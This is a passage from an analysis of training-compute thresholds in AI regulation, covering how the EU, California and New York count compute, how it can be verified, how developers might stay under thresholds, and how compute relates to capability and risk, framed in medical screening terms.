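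Much of the difficulty in estimating training compute comes from reinforcement learning. The model makes many attempts at a problem, a program or another model scores them, and training strengthens whatever led to the good ones. Producing an attempt takes about two operations per parameter per token, because there is no correction step, while learning from it takes about six. The formula 6 × parameters × tokens therefore doesn't fit when the model learns from only a few of its many attempts.

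The European Commission does not explicitly mention these attempts, but its general rule appears to cover them because the good attempts would not exist without the rest. The Commission excludes the compute used to train a scoring model, but has no explicit rule for the compute used to run that model millions of times to score answers. Two careful developers could interpret this differently and report different totals for identical training.

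#### Synthetic data

Developers increasingly train models on text generated by other models. If a developer generates 100 samples and keeps the best 10, the European Commission wants it to count the compute used to generate all 100. Generation can easily take more compute than training. Suppose the two models are the same size and the samples are of equal length. Generating a token takes 2 operations per parameter and training on one takes 6, so generating 100 samples and training once on 10 of them uses 200 operations on generation for every 60 on training.

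The 200 are not counted if the public can access the data. The Commission excludes them because a developer who collects text from the internet may be unable to tell which of it a machine wrote. A developer could therefore lower its count by publishing its own synthetic data. This is probably not a serious loophole, since few companies would want to give competitors such a useful resource merely to avoid a notification.

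#### Distillation

In distillation, a developer trains a smaller model to imitate a larger one. Suppose the larger model took 2 × 10^26 operations to train and the smaller one takes 5 × 10^24. The European Commission excludes the larger model's training compute from the smaller model's total, which therefore stays below 10^25 unless the compute used to generate private examples for the smaller model pushes it over.

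The version of New York's RAISE Act that Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025 covered a model distilled from a frontier model if the distilled model's compute cost more than $5 million, according to Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act*. At the chip prices that Heim and Koessler used in 2024, $5 million buys about 7 × 10^24 operations, which is below the EU's threshold and a small fraction of New York's general threshold of 10^26. Lawmakers had agreed to amend the act in January 2026, and Mondaq expected the amended act to still cover distilled models.

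If regulators added a larger model's compute to the total for every model trained with its help, they would catch many small models of little concern. Ignoring that compute lets a model gain some of the abilities of a 10^26-operation run while its own total stays far below that figure. New York's minimum cost is a sensible compromise, but it requires the state to know which models were used to train others.

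#### Discarded runs

Developers try many small runs before a large one, and some large runs fail. The European Commission excludes compute that improved the model "only through lessons learnt by humans", such as research that produced a better training method. It therefore doesn't count compute used for failed experiments, but it does count compute used to generate synthetic data that the developer later discarded, because the developer had to generate those samples to find the good ones.

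It is less clear whether a developer should count training that it later discards. If a run goes wrong after two weeks and the developer restarts it from a copy saved a week earlier, the lost week contributes nothing to the finished parameters, which is a reason to exclude it. A developer that estimates compute from chip-hours would include that week unless it subtracted the time. The difference may be only a few percent, well within the permitted error, but a company close to the threshold has an incentive to exclude the lost week.

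Training compute totals could omit more research computation as companies use AI models to do more of their research. In November 2026, an expert panel convened by Governor Newsom recommended that developers disclose how much computing they use to automate AI development, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. That figure would be separate from any particular model's training total.

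#### Changes to someone else's model

Many companies build on a model that another company has trained. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies such a model normally becomes the provider of the result only if the modification uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original. For Llama 3.1 405B, that means more than about 1.3 × 10^25 operations. A company that exceeded this amount would take on the duties for a model with systemic risk. The Commission's *General FAQ* says that this should happen only in exceptional cases, so most fine-tuning does not give the modifier a provider's duties.

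The Commission chose a fraction because training a larger model on the same data takes more compute, so a fixed number would treat the same modification differently depending on the size of the original model. California's vetoed bill, SB 1047, used a fixed number. According to *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, the bill would have applied to anyone who fine-tuned a covered model using at least 3 × 10^25 operations at a cost of more than $10 million.

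The European Commission's normal threshold for a modifier is a third of the compute used to train the original model. If the original developer keeps that figure secret and the modifier can't estimate it, the Commission substitutes a third of 10^25 operations, or about 3.3 × 10^24, for any original with systemic risk. This can be much stricter than the normal rule. If the original took 10^26 operations to train, the normal threshold would be about 3.3 × 10^25, ten times higher than the substitute.

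The rule also leaves a small gap. One company could train a model with 8 × 10^24 operations and another could add 2.5 × 10^24, bringing the total to 1.05 × 10^25, which is above the threshold. Neither would have to notify the Commission, because the first company's own model is below the threshold and the second company, having added less than a third of the original compute, would not normally become a provider. This can happen only if the original model took more than 7.5 × 10^24 operations. The Commission also treats the one-third rule as indicative, so it could depart from it, or it could designate the model by its own decision.

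The more serious weakness is that small amounts of compute can greatly change a model. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that improvements after pre-training can help as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute, and most of those improvements would use far less than a third of the original training compute. A rule strict enough to cover them would also classify thousands of companies as providers when they had only adapted a model to their own documents.

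### Who can check the number

The developer can most easily check how much compute a training run used. It has records of which chips it used, for how long and at what speed, and it knows the size of its model and the amount of training data. It needs most of this information to run its business, so calculating the total compute takes very little extra work.

A regulator with access to a developer's records can estimate training compute from the model's parameters and training tokens, then check the result against the chip records. If the first method gives 9 × 10^24 operations and the second gives 3 × 10^25, the regulator can ask the developer to explain the difference. There might be a good explanation, such as failed runs, but a developer that wanted to hide a large run would have to falsify both sets of records consistently. Capability evaluations can be harder to verify, because a regulator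 may have to repeat an expensive test to find out whether a company did it properly.

The European AI Office can now demand such records. Developers above the threshold must report a total, but one that believes or claims it is below files nothing. If it should have notified the European Commission, the Commission can still classify the model and fine the company, provided it has some reason to investigate. California's law does not require developers to report their training totals, so each company decides for itself whether it is a frontier developer.

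Cloud providers, which rent out computing power, could help verify training compute because they know how many chips a customer used, what kind and for how long. They don't see the model itself. Heim and Koessler count this as an advantage, but it also limits what providers can confirm. A provider may not be able to tell whether a customer used 100,000 chips to train one model, train ten, or answer users' questions.

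A cloud provider is better at estimating the most compute a customer could have used than the amount it did use. A customer that rents 10,000 H100 chips for 30 days could perform at most about 2.6 × 10^25 operations, even if every chip ran continuously at about 10^15 operations per second. It could not have reached 10^26 operations on those chips in that time. Regulators could use such limits to rule out most companies and question the few that remain.

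Checking training compute with cloud providers works well for a company that rents all its chips from one independent provider, but badly for the largest developers. Google, Meta and xAI run their own data centres, so there is no outside provider to ask. Amazon and Microsoft rent computing power to AI companies they have also invested in. When a developer rents from several clouds, each provider sees only part of the total. Adding up the parts would require either a duty on cloud providers to report large customers or a regulator with the power to ask them all.

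People outside an AI company can only estimate how much compute it used to train a model. When California passed SB 53 in 2025, the Carnegie Endowment (2025) had to rely on outside analysts to judge which models exceeded 10^26 operations. Those analysts thought that only a few did, including recent models from OpenAI and xAI. Analysts typically start with the reported number of chips and guess the rest. If they know that a company had 50,000 H100s but not whether the training run lasted two months or four, their estimate could be anywhere from 10^26 to 2 × 10^26 operations, assuming 40 percent utilisation.

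Such guesses can put a model on the wrong side of a threshold. Ethan Mollick, a business professor, posted a correction to his article about new models after Anthropic told him that its Claude Sonnet 3.7 would not count as a 10^26-operation model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train (reposted in Willison, 2025). At Heim and Koessler's prices, $30 million would pay for about 4 × 10^25 operations. That would put the model above the EU's threshold and below California's, though chip prices may have changed and Anthropic did not say what its cost included.

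The correction also came from the company, and no outsider could confirm it. Nor could outsiders confirm David Sacks's figure of about 10^27 for the leading models. Public debate about where to set a threshold therefore depends on numbers that most participants can't check. Compute figures can still be useful to a regulator with access to the records, but they are easy to verify only with that access.

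### Staying below the threshold

The best argument that developers won't evade a compute threshold is that, with a given design and training method, using less compute produces a less capable model. Heim and Koessler contrast this with a threshold based on a benchmark, a standard test of ability, where a developer might be able to lower a model's score on one benchmark without making the model less useful. They don't treat better algorithms as evasion, because a developer would adopt those anyway.

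This argument is strong when a company would have to give up a lot of compute to stay below the threshold. If the leading models take 10^27 operations to train, a developer that wanted to stay below 10^25 would have to give up 99 percent of that compute. No leading company would accept that to avoid notifying the Commission and testing its model.

A threshold is much easier to evade when a planned training run would only slightly exceed it. A developer that had planned a run of 1.1 × 10^25 operations could stop at 9.9 × 10^24, and the model would be barely less capable. The developer would lose a tenth of its compute, equivalent to about a month of growth at fourfold a year. The permitted error also makes evasion easier, since a developer with several defensible ways to estimate its total could choose the one that gives the lowest answer. A regulator should expect some models to end up just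 below any threshold. Those models will be about as capable as the ones just above it, so a regulator that considers it important to examine models at 10^25 operations should set its threshold somewhat lower.

The European Commission has dealt with the simplest ways to split a training run. A provider can't restart the compute count by calling the second half of its training a new model, because later development belongs to the same model. If it trains two models separately and merges their weights, it must add their compute totals. Spreading one run across several cloud services doesn't change the legal total, though it makes the run harder to detect.

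Separate companies could still exploit the narrow gap in the one-third rule. A developer could also keep several specialised models separate, each below the threshold, and build a product that sends each question to the right one. The Commission counts compute for each model, so it would not add up the compute used to train them all. How much danger this adds depends on whether the specialised models can do more together than one model of the same size. A developer would probably choose such a design to save money before it considered the AI Act.

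Distillation is harder to deal with, because the developer can keep much of the larger model's ability while reporting only the smaller model's compute. If the same company trained both, the larger model should have crossed the threshold itself, but the company might try to keep that model in-house and off the market. The European Commission treats a model as placed on the market if the company uses it for internal processes that are essential to a product or service it provides to others. A model used only to train a commercial one arguably qualifies, though the Commission's guidelines don't address this case.

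A developer without the money or chips for a run above the threshold can train a smaller model on answers collected from a rival's larger model through its ordinary paid service. The developer's records would be accurate and its compute total low, so a regulator who checked every operation would find nothing wrong. To catch such a model, the law would need a rule like New York's about where the training data came from, or a regulator willing to designate models based on what they can do.

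## How well training compute predicts capability and risk

An accurate compute total helps a regulator only if models with higher totals are more likely to be dangerous. A compute threshold can work as an initial filter even if this correlation is loose, as long as it is dependable. Stool tests for cancer work the same way. They detect blood, and most people who test positive have no cancer, but cancer is more common among them than among everyone else.

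Heim and Koessler identified three links between training compute and risk, from compute to loss, loss to capability, and capability to risk. Errors build up across these links. If each link had a correlation of 0.8 (where 1 is perfect and 0 is none) and the errors were unrelated, the correlation between compute and risk would be 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 0.5. Nobody has measured the real correlations, but the example shows why compute is a worse proxy for risk than capability is. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) makes the same comparison and concludes that regulators should not use compute to decide whether a risky activity may go ahead.

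### From compute to loss

Researchers can train a series of language models with different amounts of compute, record each one's loss (its error in predicting the next piece of text), and fit a curve through the results. The curve is called a scaling law, and its simplest form is:

loss = a × C^(−b)

The relationship is loss = aC^(−b), where C is the training compute and a and b are constants that researchers estimate from data. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI found b to be about 0.05 for language models. Using ten times as much compute then multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.05), or 0.89, a reduction of 11 percent. The percentage reduction is the same from 10^22 to 10^23 operations as from 10^25 to 10^26. Halving the loss takes about a million times as much compute. Two models trained with 9.9 × 10^24 and 1.01 × 10^25 operations, on either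 side of the EU's threshold of 10^25, would differ in loss by about 0.1 percent.

This is the best-established of the three links. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) treats the predictability of loss as one reason compute has been a reasonable proxy for capability. But a scaling law describes one model design trained in one way, and a better design has a different curve. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compared the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the older LSTM. An LSTM needed 6.3 times as much compute to match a transformer trained with 10^15 operations, and 26 times as much to match one trained with 3 × 10^16, according to *The least understood driver of AI progress*, an essay by the research organisation Epoch AI.

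Hooker also questions how far researchers can extrapolate these curves. Each data point requires training a model, which is expensive, so researchers often fit scaling laws to fewer than 100 points. Small errors in the fit then grow when the curve is extended over several orders of magnitude. She is right that this makes it hard to predict the loss of a model a thousand times larger than any yet trained, but a filter only requires that loss keep falling as compute rises.

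### From loss to capability

Better text prediction matters to regulators only if it makes a model better at other things, which it usually does. Over about eight months in 2024, Meta released eight text-only Llama 3 models, ranging from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters. Training methods had little time to improve between releases, so the models come close to an experiment in which only scale changes. tmychow's newsletter post *Pre-training isn't dead, it’s just resting* uses them to estimate how benchmark scores rise with pre-training compute, then compares that trend with the improvement from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5, which OpenAI trained with about ten times the pre-training compute. GPT-4.5 matched the trend or slightly beat it.

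Hooker notes that the ability to write code has improved fairly predictably over ten orders of magnitude of compute, while other abilities have improved erratically. On a few tasks, larger models have done worse than smaller ones. Heim and Koessler accept this but point out that on some of those tasks, even larger models did better again.

Some researchers think that some sudden jumps in ability come from the way people measure it. Suppose a sum has a ten-digit answer and a model gets each digit right 80 percent of the time. If the errors are independent, it gets the whole answer right about 11 percent of the time. At 95 percent per digit, that rises to about 60 percent. A test that gives credit only for fully correct answers would show a leap, even if the underlying skill improved steadily.

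That explanation is only partly reassuring, because some dangerous tasks have the same structure. A cyberattack with ten steps may fail if any step fails, so a model could go from useless to dangerous over a fairly small range of compute. A regulator could not locate that range from the smooth loss curve.

How well compute predicts capability also varies by field. Specialised biological tools, such as those that predict protein shapes, generally need about a hundredth of the compute of general-purpose models, according to Heim and Koessler. Data quality matters much more for these tools, and their scaling laws are less well established. Hooker adds that a multilingual model needs more compute for each extra language, so a single threshold may catch it but miss an equally capable English-only model. Compute is therefore most informative for comparing models of the same kind. The EU's 10^25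 threshold applies only to general-purpose models, which avoids comparing them with specialised tools but does not account for the number of languages a model covers.

### From capability to risk

More capable models can do more harm when someone misuses them. People also use them more widely and rely on them more, so a failure can affect more people. But a more capable model may also make fewer mistakes and be harder to trick into ignoring its instructions. Heim and Koessler say that nobody has the data to tell which effect is larger.

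Two copies of the same model can pose quite different risks. A company might offer one through a website, where it can watch for misuse, and publish the weights of the other for anyone to download and alter. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which experts wrote at Governor Newsom's request, says compute has limited power to predict risk because it leaves out how models are distributed and adopted. Hooker gives the example of two models trained with equal compute, which a compute threshold treats alike even though only one has had safety training.

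These reasons count strongly against using compute as a measure of risk, but less against using it as a filter. For screening purposes, a model is dangerous if a full examination would find it able to cause large-scale harm. The number of people who want to misuse it doesn't affect that ability. Safety training and release methods do affect what should happen to a model, and an examiner can consider them after the filter selects it. The California report similarly concluded that compute thresholds may work best as a cheap initial filter, if governments use them at all.

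### Hooker's critique and the reply

Hooker lists large models that perform worse than much smaller ones. Falcon 180B, released in 2023 with 180 billion parameters, performs much worse than Meta's Llama-3 8B, which has 8 billion, and than other models with 27 billion and 35 billion. She also found that, among models with up to 13 billion parameters, the best daily scores on a public leaderboard rose from an average of about 39 percent to 77 percent in two years. Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024), a policy paper based on her essay, adds that researchers have removed a significant share of some models' weights without hurting performance.

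Parameter counts exaggerate the difference in compute in Hooker's Falcon example. Falcon's training data had 3.5 trillion tokens and Llama-3 8B's had about 15 trillion, so the formula 6 × parameters × tokens gives about 3.8 × 10^24 operations for Falcon and 7 × 10^23 for Llama. Falcon had 22 times the parameters but only about five times the compute. Llama, released seven months later, still outperformed it, so Hooker's example holds but is less striking.

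Heim and Koessler reply that Hooker raises relevant challenges but lacks nuance about the purpose of thresholds and misrepresents the rules that use them. They agree with her that compute is too crude to sort models into tiers of risk, but they want to use it only to select models for examination. If a threshold were low enough to cover Falcon 180B, its developer would spend some time and money testing the model and find nothing alarming.

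This reply answers several of her points. Screening will catch some large models that turn out to be harmless, but tests can identify them. Tests can also show what safety training has achieved. She argues that nobody can predict which abilities appear at which scale, which is a reason to test large models, though it is still a good objection to anyone who claims to know the scale at which danger begins.

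Her statistical argument is weaker. She says fixed cutoffs work for things like birth weight, which follow a stable bell curve, whereas a few models use vastly more compute than the rest. But online platforms also vary widely in their number of users, and the EU can still apply its fixed threshold of 45 million. An uneven distribution therefore doesn't make a fixed cutoff unworkable, though one that changes every year might.

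Small models keep getting better, so a fixed threshold will miss more and more models that ought to be examined. Later tests can't correct this, because nobody has to test a model that the filter leaves out. Heim and Koessler accept that this will happen, but they expect the relationship between compute and risk to change gradually and want regulators to update the threshold as it does. Their disagreement with critics is therefore largely about how fast that relationship is changing.

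### How fast the relationship is changing

Algorithmic efficiency is how little training compute a given level of ability requires. If it improves by a factor of g each year, an ability that needs C operations today will need C / g^t after t years. The requirement falls tenfold every 1 / log10(g) years. With g = 3, for example, an ability that needs 10^26 operations today will need 10^25 in about 2.1 years.

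The best-known estimates of g are close to 3. Ho and colleagues (2024) studied 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 and found that the pre-training compute needed for a fixed level of performance halved every 8.4 months, or a factor of 2.7 a year. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), which cites this result, gives a 95 percent confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. *The Price of Progress* (2025) measured the cost of running models rather than training them, so it supports the training estimate only indirectly. It found that the price of a given benchmark score fell five- to tenfold a year, or about threefold after adjusting for competition and cheaper hardware. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* cites both estimates, along with a guess of about fourfold by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic.

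Other estimates are much higher. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) combined many benchmarks into one scale of capability, and its main method gave about 6, according to Epoch AI's summary. A more direct comparison of models gave a median of about 10, but results ranged from 2 to 400 and the paper calls the method quite unreliable. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from MIRI, a research institute that warns of catastrophic risks from AI, looked for the model that reached each capability level with the least compute at each date. A weighted average of the resulting trends gave 60, while Epoch AI lists the median from the same analysis as 16. Epoch AI's best guess, including post-training, is about 10, with an 80 percent chance of being between 2 and 50.

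At least one estimate is lower. Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* used records from a competition to train a small language model quickly and found a factor of about 1.6 a year when the data and model size stay fixed.

The table applies these rates to an ability that needs 10^26 operations today.

| Yearly improvement (g) | Source | Years until it needs 10^25 | Compute needed after three years |
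|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6 | Gundlach, with data and size fixed | 4.9 | 2.4 × 10^25 |
| 3 | *The Price of Progress* | 2.1 | 3.7 × 10^24 |
| 6 | *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, main method | 1.3 | 4.6 × 10^23 |
| 10 | Epoch AI, best guess | 1.0 | 1.0 × 10^23 |
| 16 | MIRI, median | 0.8 | 2.4 × 10^22 |
| 60 | MIRI, weighted average | 0.6 | 4.6 × 10^20 |

The values at the bottom of the last column are implausible. A single A100 chip could perform 4.6 × 10^20 operations in under three weeks, and one chip is unlikely to reproduce a present-day run of 10^26 operations soon. High rates measured over a few months probably can't continue for years. Epoch AI has a similar worry about its own guess. OpenAI's GPT-2 and the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so tenfold yearly progress would imply a millionfold gain in efficiency between two fairly similar designs.

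The estimates disagree partly because they count different things. Gundlach's low figure excludes gains from better data, which Epoch AI thinks account for much of the progress, while MIRI's method includes them. The broader measure is more relevant to a regulator with a fixed threshold, because a dangerous model that stays below the cutoff through better data is no less dangerous. The measure should also count distillation for the same reason. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, an early distilled model that kept 97 percent of the original's capabilities and took 3 percent of its training compute.

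Efficiency may also improve faster for large training runs than for small ones. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* attributes 72 percent of the measured gains, on a logarithmic scale, to the move from LSTMs to transformers, whose advantage grows with compute. It suggests that for runs of 10^16 operations, a decade of better algorithms may have produced only a 20-fold gain, less than the 32-fold gain from better hardware. If so, small developers benefit less from new methods than the headline figures imply, which strengthens the case for a compute filter. But the researchers extrapolated to 10^23 operations from experiments that used no more than 10^18. Gains that come from a few big design changes could also arrive suddenly, which an average yearly rate would not predict.

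At any of the higher rates, a threshold that isn't updated soon misses models as capable as those it once caught. *The Closing Window* (2026), which puts the range of estimates at 3 to 60, concludes that governments would have to lower a threshold once developers could train catastrophically dangerous models below it. It also warns that developers could eventually train such models on small, unmonitored clusters. If one consumer graphics card were enough, regulation based on compute would probably become unworkable.

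A fixed threshold can still provide some warning before then. According to Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, the breakthroughs that produced the largest efficiency gains took large amounts of compute to develop and test, so a new dangerous ability may well appear first in a large model that crosses the threshold. A regulator that examined that model would have perhaps two years at g = 3, or ten months at g = 16, before models trained with a tenth of the compute caught up. The time might be shorter in practice, because Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* predicts that any frontier ability will be widely available in less than a year, through open models that run on a personal computer.

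### Reinforcement learning and computation at the time of use

Most of these estimates take little account of post-training, because developers publish few figures for it. Post-training has probably weakened the connection between compute and capability more than anything else since 2024. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) explains that developers used to spend about 100 times as much compute on pre-training as on post-training. Around September 2024, they learned to use reinforcement learning to produce reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Epoch AI estimates that these methods let a developer reach the same performance with roughly a tenth of the pre-training compute, though it cautions that the figure comes from limited data and varies by benchmark.

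In Epoch AI's illustration, a model with $200 million of pre-training and $2 million of ordinary post-training performs about as well as one with $20 million of pre-training and $2 million of reasoning training. The EU counts reinforcement learning towards total training compute, but this barely narrows the gap between the two models, because the second still costs only about a ninth as much to train in total.

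Each new generation of GPT had used about 100 times as much training compute as the last, and Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* calculates that GPT-5 would have needed 10^27 operations of pre-training to continue the pattern. OpenAI has not published the totals, but Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5, released in August 2025, very likely used less training compute than GPT-4.5, which came out earlier that year. GPT-5 was still better than GPT-4.5 at many useful tasks, including coding and search.

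Epoch AI thinks OpenAI chose the smaller model because it was short of time. Reinforcement learning on a model as large as GPT-4.5 would have needed more experiments and more data, and competitors were already ahead in coding. Epoch AI expected the dip in training compute to be temporary, because post-training compute was growing so fast that it would soon make up a large share of the total. If correct, David Sacks's figure of about 10^27 for the leading models in October 2026 would fit that forecast.

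Heim and Koessler predicted in 2024 that improvements after pre-training would not let a model skip several generations of scaling. That prediction has held up, since the tenfold compute saving from reasoning training is only half of one GPT generation on a logarithmic scale. But the European and Californian thresholds are also only a factor of ten apart. Heim and Koessler suggested that regulators could leave a safety margin of about that size for future improvements in post-training, and reasoning training alone would have used it up.

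Developers can also improve a model's answers by using more computation when it runs, either letting it reason for longer or having it try a problem many times and keeping the best attempt. Suppose a model has a 5 percent chance of writing a working program on each try, and a computer can check whether the program works. If the tries are independent, ten of them give a 40 percent chance of at least one success, and a hundred give more than 99 percent. The model's training compute is the same in every case. Repeated tries help less when answers are hard to check or when the tries all fail for the same reason, as they often do.

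Developers can trade computation used in training for computation used in answering, over a wide range. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* cites an estimate by Villalobos and Atkinson (2023) that a developer can cut the computation needed for each answer tenfold by using ten to a hundred times more for training. A developer could also do the reverse, training a smaller model and using more computation for each answer. The extra computation recurs with every answer, which makes this approach unattractive for a popular chatbot but not for someone who needs only one good answer.

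*A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* therefore recommends that any measure of performance include the computation used when a model runs. Regulators would find it difficult to include this computation in a filter they apply before training, because a developer can't know how much its customers will later use. *Beyond Training* (2026) suggests still using training compute to identify potentially capable models early, and using other rules to govern what happens after training.

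Heim and Koessler also argue that some of these improvements help large models more than small ones. If everyone adopts the same methods, the models with the most training compute will still tend to be the most capable. This is a good reason to think compute will continue to rank models correctly. But a fixed threshold can still become outdated, because a model that ranks well below the leaders may now be able to do things that only the leaders could do when lawmakers set it.

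### All models and leading models

Training compute is much better at separating small models from large ones than at ranking the large ones, because models of the same age also differ in design, data and post-training. Suppose these differences typically make a model perform as if it had been trained with three times as much compute, or a third as much (formally, a standard deviation of half an order of magnitude). A model with 1,000 times the compute of another will then almost certainly be more capable. With ten times the compute, it will be more capable about 92 percent of the time, and with twice the compute, only about two times in three. These percentages depend on a spread chosen for illustration, but any realistic spread would produce the same pattern.

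Training compute predicts capability well over a range as wide as that of the Llama 3 models, but the leading models of 2023 to 2025 spanned a narrower one. According to Epoch AI, most of the best models released in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its training compute, among them Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's o3. Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth used more than that but did not clearly outperform them. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 used about a fifth of the compute of xAI's Grok 4, released a month earlier, and performed about as well.

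When GPT-4 was still a leading model, Transformer defended compute thresholds by writing that the most advanced language models had consistently been the ones trained with the most compute. That is no longer reliably true. For example, Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, told Transformer he believes OpenAI thought GPT-4.5 was worse at coding than Anthropic's smaller Claude 3.6 Sonnet.

Models of different ages can also differ in capability despite using similar training compute. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, released in 2025, used about as much training compute as GPT-3 did in 2020, but Epoch AI reports that it does substantially better on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many academic subjects.

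A filter mostly has to separate a few very large models from the thousands of small ones released around the same time, and training compute can do this well. Compute works badly for models close to the cutoff, wherever lawmakers set it. It would also be a poor way to choose which of several leading models most needs a closer look, since two of them may differ fivefold in compute without differing in capability or risk.

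## False positives and false negatives in the terms of medical screening

Training compute is only a rough guide to how dangerous a model is, so any cutoff misclassifies some models. A harmless model above the cutoff is a false positive, and a dangerous model below it is a false negative. Raising the cutoff reduces false positives but increases false negatives. Medical screening involves the same tradeoff, and applying its measures of error to compute thresholds shows how much their defenders have to assume.

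### Four possible outcomes

Suppose a regulator could examine every model fully and accurately, whatever its training compute. Each model would fall into one of four groups.

| | Dangerous | Harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Above the cutoff | True positive | False positive |
| Below the cutoff | False negative (miss) | True negative |

Three measures follow from the table:

sensitivity = true positives / (true positives + false negatives)

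specificity = true negatives / (true negatives + false positives)

positive predictive value = true positives / (true positives + false positives)

Sensitivity is the share of dangerous models that the cutoff flags, and specificity is the share of harmless models that it does not flag. Positive predictive value is the share of flagged models that are dangerous. A cutoff can have high sensitivity but low positive predictive value, or the reverse. A developer whose model has just crossed the cutoff will care most about positive predictive value, while someone worried about a disaster will care most about sensitivity.

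Positive predictive value also depends on prevalence, the share of all models that are dangerous. *How does age affect baseline screening mammography performance measures?* sets out the two steps for breast screening. Among everyone screened, the proportion of true positives is sensitivity times prevalence, and the proportion of false positives is (1 − specificity) times (1 − prevalence). Therefore:

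positive predictive value = (sensitivity × prevalence) / [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

If dangerous models are rare enough, even a small error rate among the many harmless models produces more false positives than there are dangerous models.

### Breast screening in the United States

*National Performance Benchmarks for Screening Digital Breast Tomosynthesis* (Onega, Kerlikowske and Lee, 2023) reports the results of 458,175 screening examinations with a newer form of mammography that combines X-rays from several angles.

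| | Cancer diagnosed within a year | No cancer diagnosed within a year |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 2,638 | 35,565 |
| Not flagged | 380 | 419,592 |

Sensitivity was 87.4 percent and specificity was 92.2 percent. Yet only 6.9 percent of the flagged examinations led to a diagnosis of cancer, so about 93 percent of them were false positives.

The screening was still useful. The chance of cancer was about 1 in 150 before screening, about 1 in 14 after a flag, and about 1 in 1,100 after a clear result. Radiologists could concentrate on the 8 percent of examinations that looked abnormal and still find seven-eighths of the cancers. Most of the false positives were also fairly easy to resolve. After a closer look, radiologists recommended a biopsy (taking a tissue sample) in only 7,546 of the 38,203 flagged cases, and about a third of those turned out to be cancer.

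Experts consider a positive predictive value of 3 to 8 percent acceptable at the first stage of breast screening. The range has an upper limit, presumably because a radiologist with a much higher value would be calling back too few women and missing cancers. Studies also support a ceiling on callbacks, above which extra positives do more harm than good, and all 11 breast screening guidelines reviewed in *Test performance metrics for breast, cervical, colon, and lung cancer screening* track how many women a programme calls back.

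When a danger is rare, even a good screening test will flag mostly harmless cases. So the fact that most models above 10^25 operations are harmless doesn't by itself show that compute thresholds are a bad filter.

### An invented example

Nobody knows how many AI models are dangerous, so the numbers in this example are invented. Out of 1,000 models, 20 are dangerous and 980 are harmless. A regulator is choosing between two compute cutoffs. The higher one has a sensitivity of 90 percent and a specificity of 95 percent. The lower one has a sensitivity of 95 percent and a specificity of 80 percent.

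| | Higher cutoff | Lower cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous models flagged | 18 | 19 |
| Harmless models flagged | 49 | 196 |
| Dangerous models missed | 2 | 1 |
| Total flagged | 67 | 215 |
| Positive predictive value | 27% | 9% |

With the higher cutoff, 27 percent of the flagged models are dangerous, about four times the figure for mammography. That share depends heavily on prevalence. If only 2 of the 1,000 models were dangerous, the same sensitivity and specificity would give a positive predictive value of about 3.5 percent. If 100 were dangerous, it would be 67 percent. People who agree on the filter's sensitivity and specificity can therefore still disagree about whether most flagged models are dangerous, because they may estimate prevalence differently.

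Lowering the cutoff catches one more dangerous model and adds 147 needless examinations. *Principles and Practice of Screening for Disease* (Wilson and Jungner, 1968), a report for the World Health Organization, gives a similar example with far fewer false positives for each extra case found. Of 100 people, 20 have anaemia, which shows up as low haemoglobin in the blood. Raising the cutoff from 10 to 12 grams per 100 millilitres flags more people, so the test finds 19 of the 20 cases instead of 15, but false positives rise from 2 to 10. Few doctors would hesitate to accept two needless referrals for each extra case of anaemia found. The AI regulator needs a way to decide whether 147 needless examinations are too many for one more dangerous model.

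### When an examination is worth its cost

Let p be the probability that a model is dangerous. Let F be the total loss from examining a harmless model (a false positive). Let M be the extra loss expected if a dangerous model goes unexamined (a miss).

If the regulator skips the model, the expected cost is p × M. If it examines the model, the expected cost of doing so needlessly is (1 − p) × F. Examination is worthwhile when p × M is larger than (1 − p) × F, which rearranges to:

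p > F / (F + M)

If examining a harmless model costs $1 million and missing a dangerous one costs $99 million, the regulator should examine any model with more than a 1 percent chance of being dangerous, even though most of the models it examines may be harmless.

In the invented example, lowering the cutoff adds 148 models, one of them dangerous, so p is 1/148, or about 0.7 percent. That equals the break-even probability when a miss is exactly 147 times as bad as a false positive. If a miss is worse than that, the regulator should lower the cutoff.

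Whether to lower the cutoff depends on how many of the added models are dangerous, not on the average for all the flagged models. Suppose a miss is 50 times as bad as a false positive, which puts the break-even probability at about 2 percent. Of the 215 models above the lower cutoff, 9 percent are dangerous, but nearly all of these are among the 67 above the higher cutoff, which the regulator would have examined anyway. Only one of the other 148 is dangerous, so the regulator would make 147 needless examinations to avoid one miss, which is as bad as 50 false positives.

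The same comparison can cover every option, including examining no models at all or all 1,000.

| Policy | Needless examinations | Misses | Cheapest when a miss costs, in needless examinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examine no models | 0 | 20 | Less than 2.7 |
| Higher cutoff | 49 | 2 | 2.7 to 147 |
| Lower cutoff | 196 | 1 | 147 to 784 |
| Examine every model | 980 | 0 | More than 784 |

The last row shows that the severity of a miss can't justify a cutoff on its own. If a miss is as bad as 10,000 needless examinations, the regulator in this example should examine every model. The example treats all models below the lower cutoff as having the same 1 in 785 chance of being dangerous, whereas most real models are so small that their chance is far lower. That difference can justify a filter, but only if compute can identify models that are almost certainly harmless.

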